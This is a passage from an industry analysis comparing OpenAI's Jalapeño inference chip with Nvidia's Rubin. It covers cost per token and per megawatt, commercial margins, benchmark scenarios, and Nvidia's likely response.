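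Shan and colleagues found Jalapeño and Rubin almost equal in output tokens per dollar. If Jalapeño also leads per megawatt, as they say, then a megawatt of Jalapeño must cost more than a megawatt of Rubin. Memory could be one reason, since Jalapeño has at least twice as much HBM4 per rated watt. OpenAI can accept the higher cost as long as it is short of power and not money, but a company with enough power and too little money would see no advantage over Rubin in these results.

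Jalapeño's relative cost partly reflects commercial terms, because OpenAI pays Broadcom's profit margin instead of Nvidia's larger one. Nvidia could narrow that difference by cutting prices. Shan and colleagues expect MTP to shift the comparison in Jalapeño's favor. That is unlikely under heavy load, where MTP did little for GB300, so chips that were tied there would stay nearly tied.

### Nvidia's response

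Nvidia doesn't appear to have answered OpenAI's figures directly. Its August announcements came too early to be a reply, and its November posts compare Rubin with GB300 without mentioning Jalapeño. If Nvidia did reply, it would presumably say that OpenAI had beaten an older system on an older test. In its August account of AgentX, Nvidia already calls fixed-length tests less representative of current work and notes that InferenceX has moved them to "maintenance mode".

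That would be a fair criticism of the test, but Nvidia can't easily use it to dismiss Jalapeño, because CoreWeave introduced Rubin with the same model and the same 8k/1k scenario, and Nvidia promoted the results. A Jalapeño run on AgentX, with DeepSeek V4 Pro or Kimi K3, could be compared directly with Rubin on work that both companies say matters.
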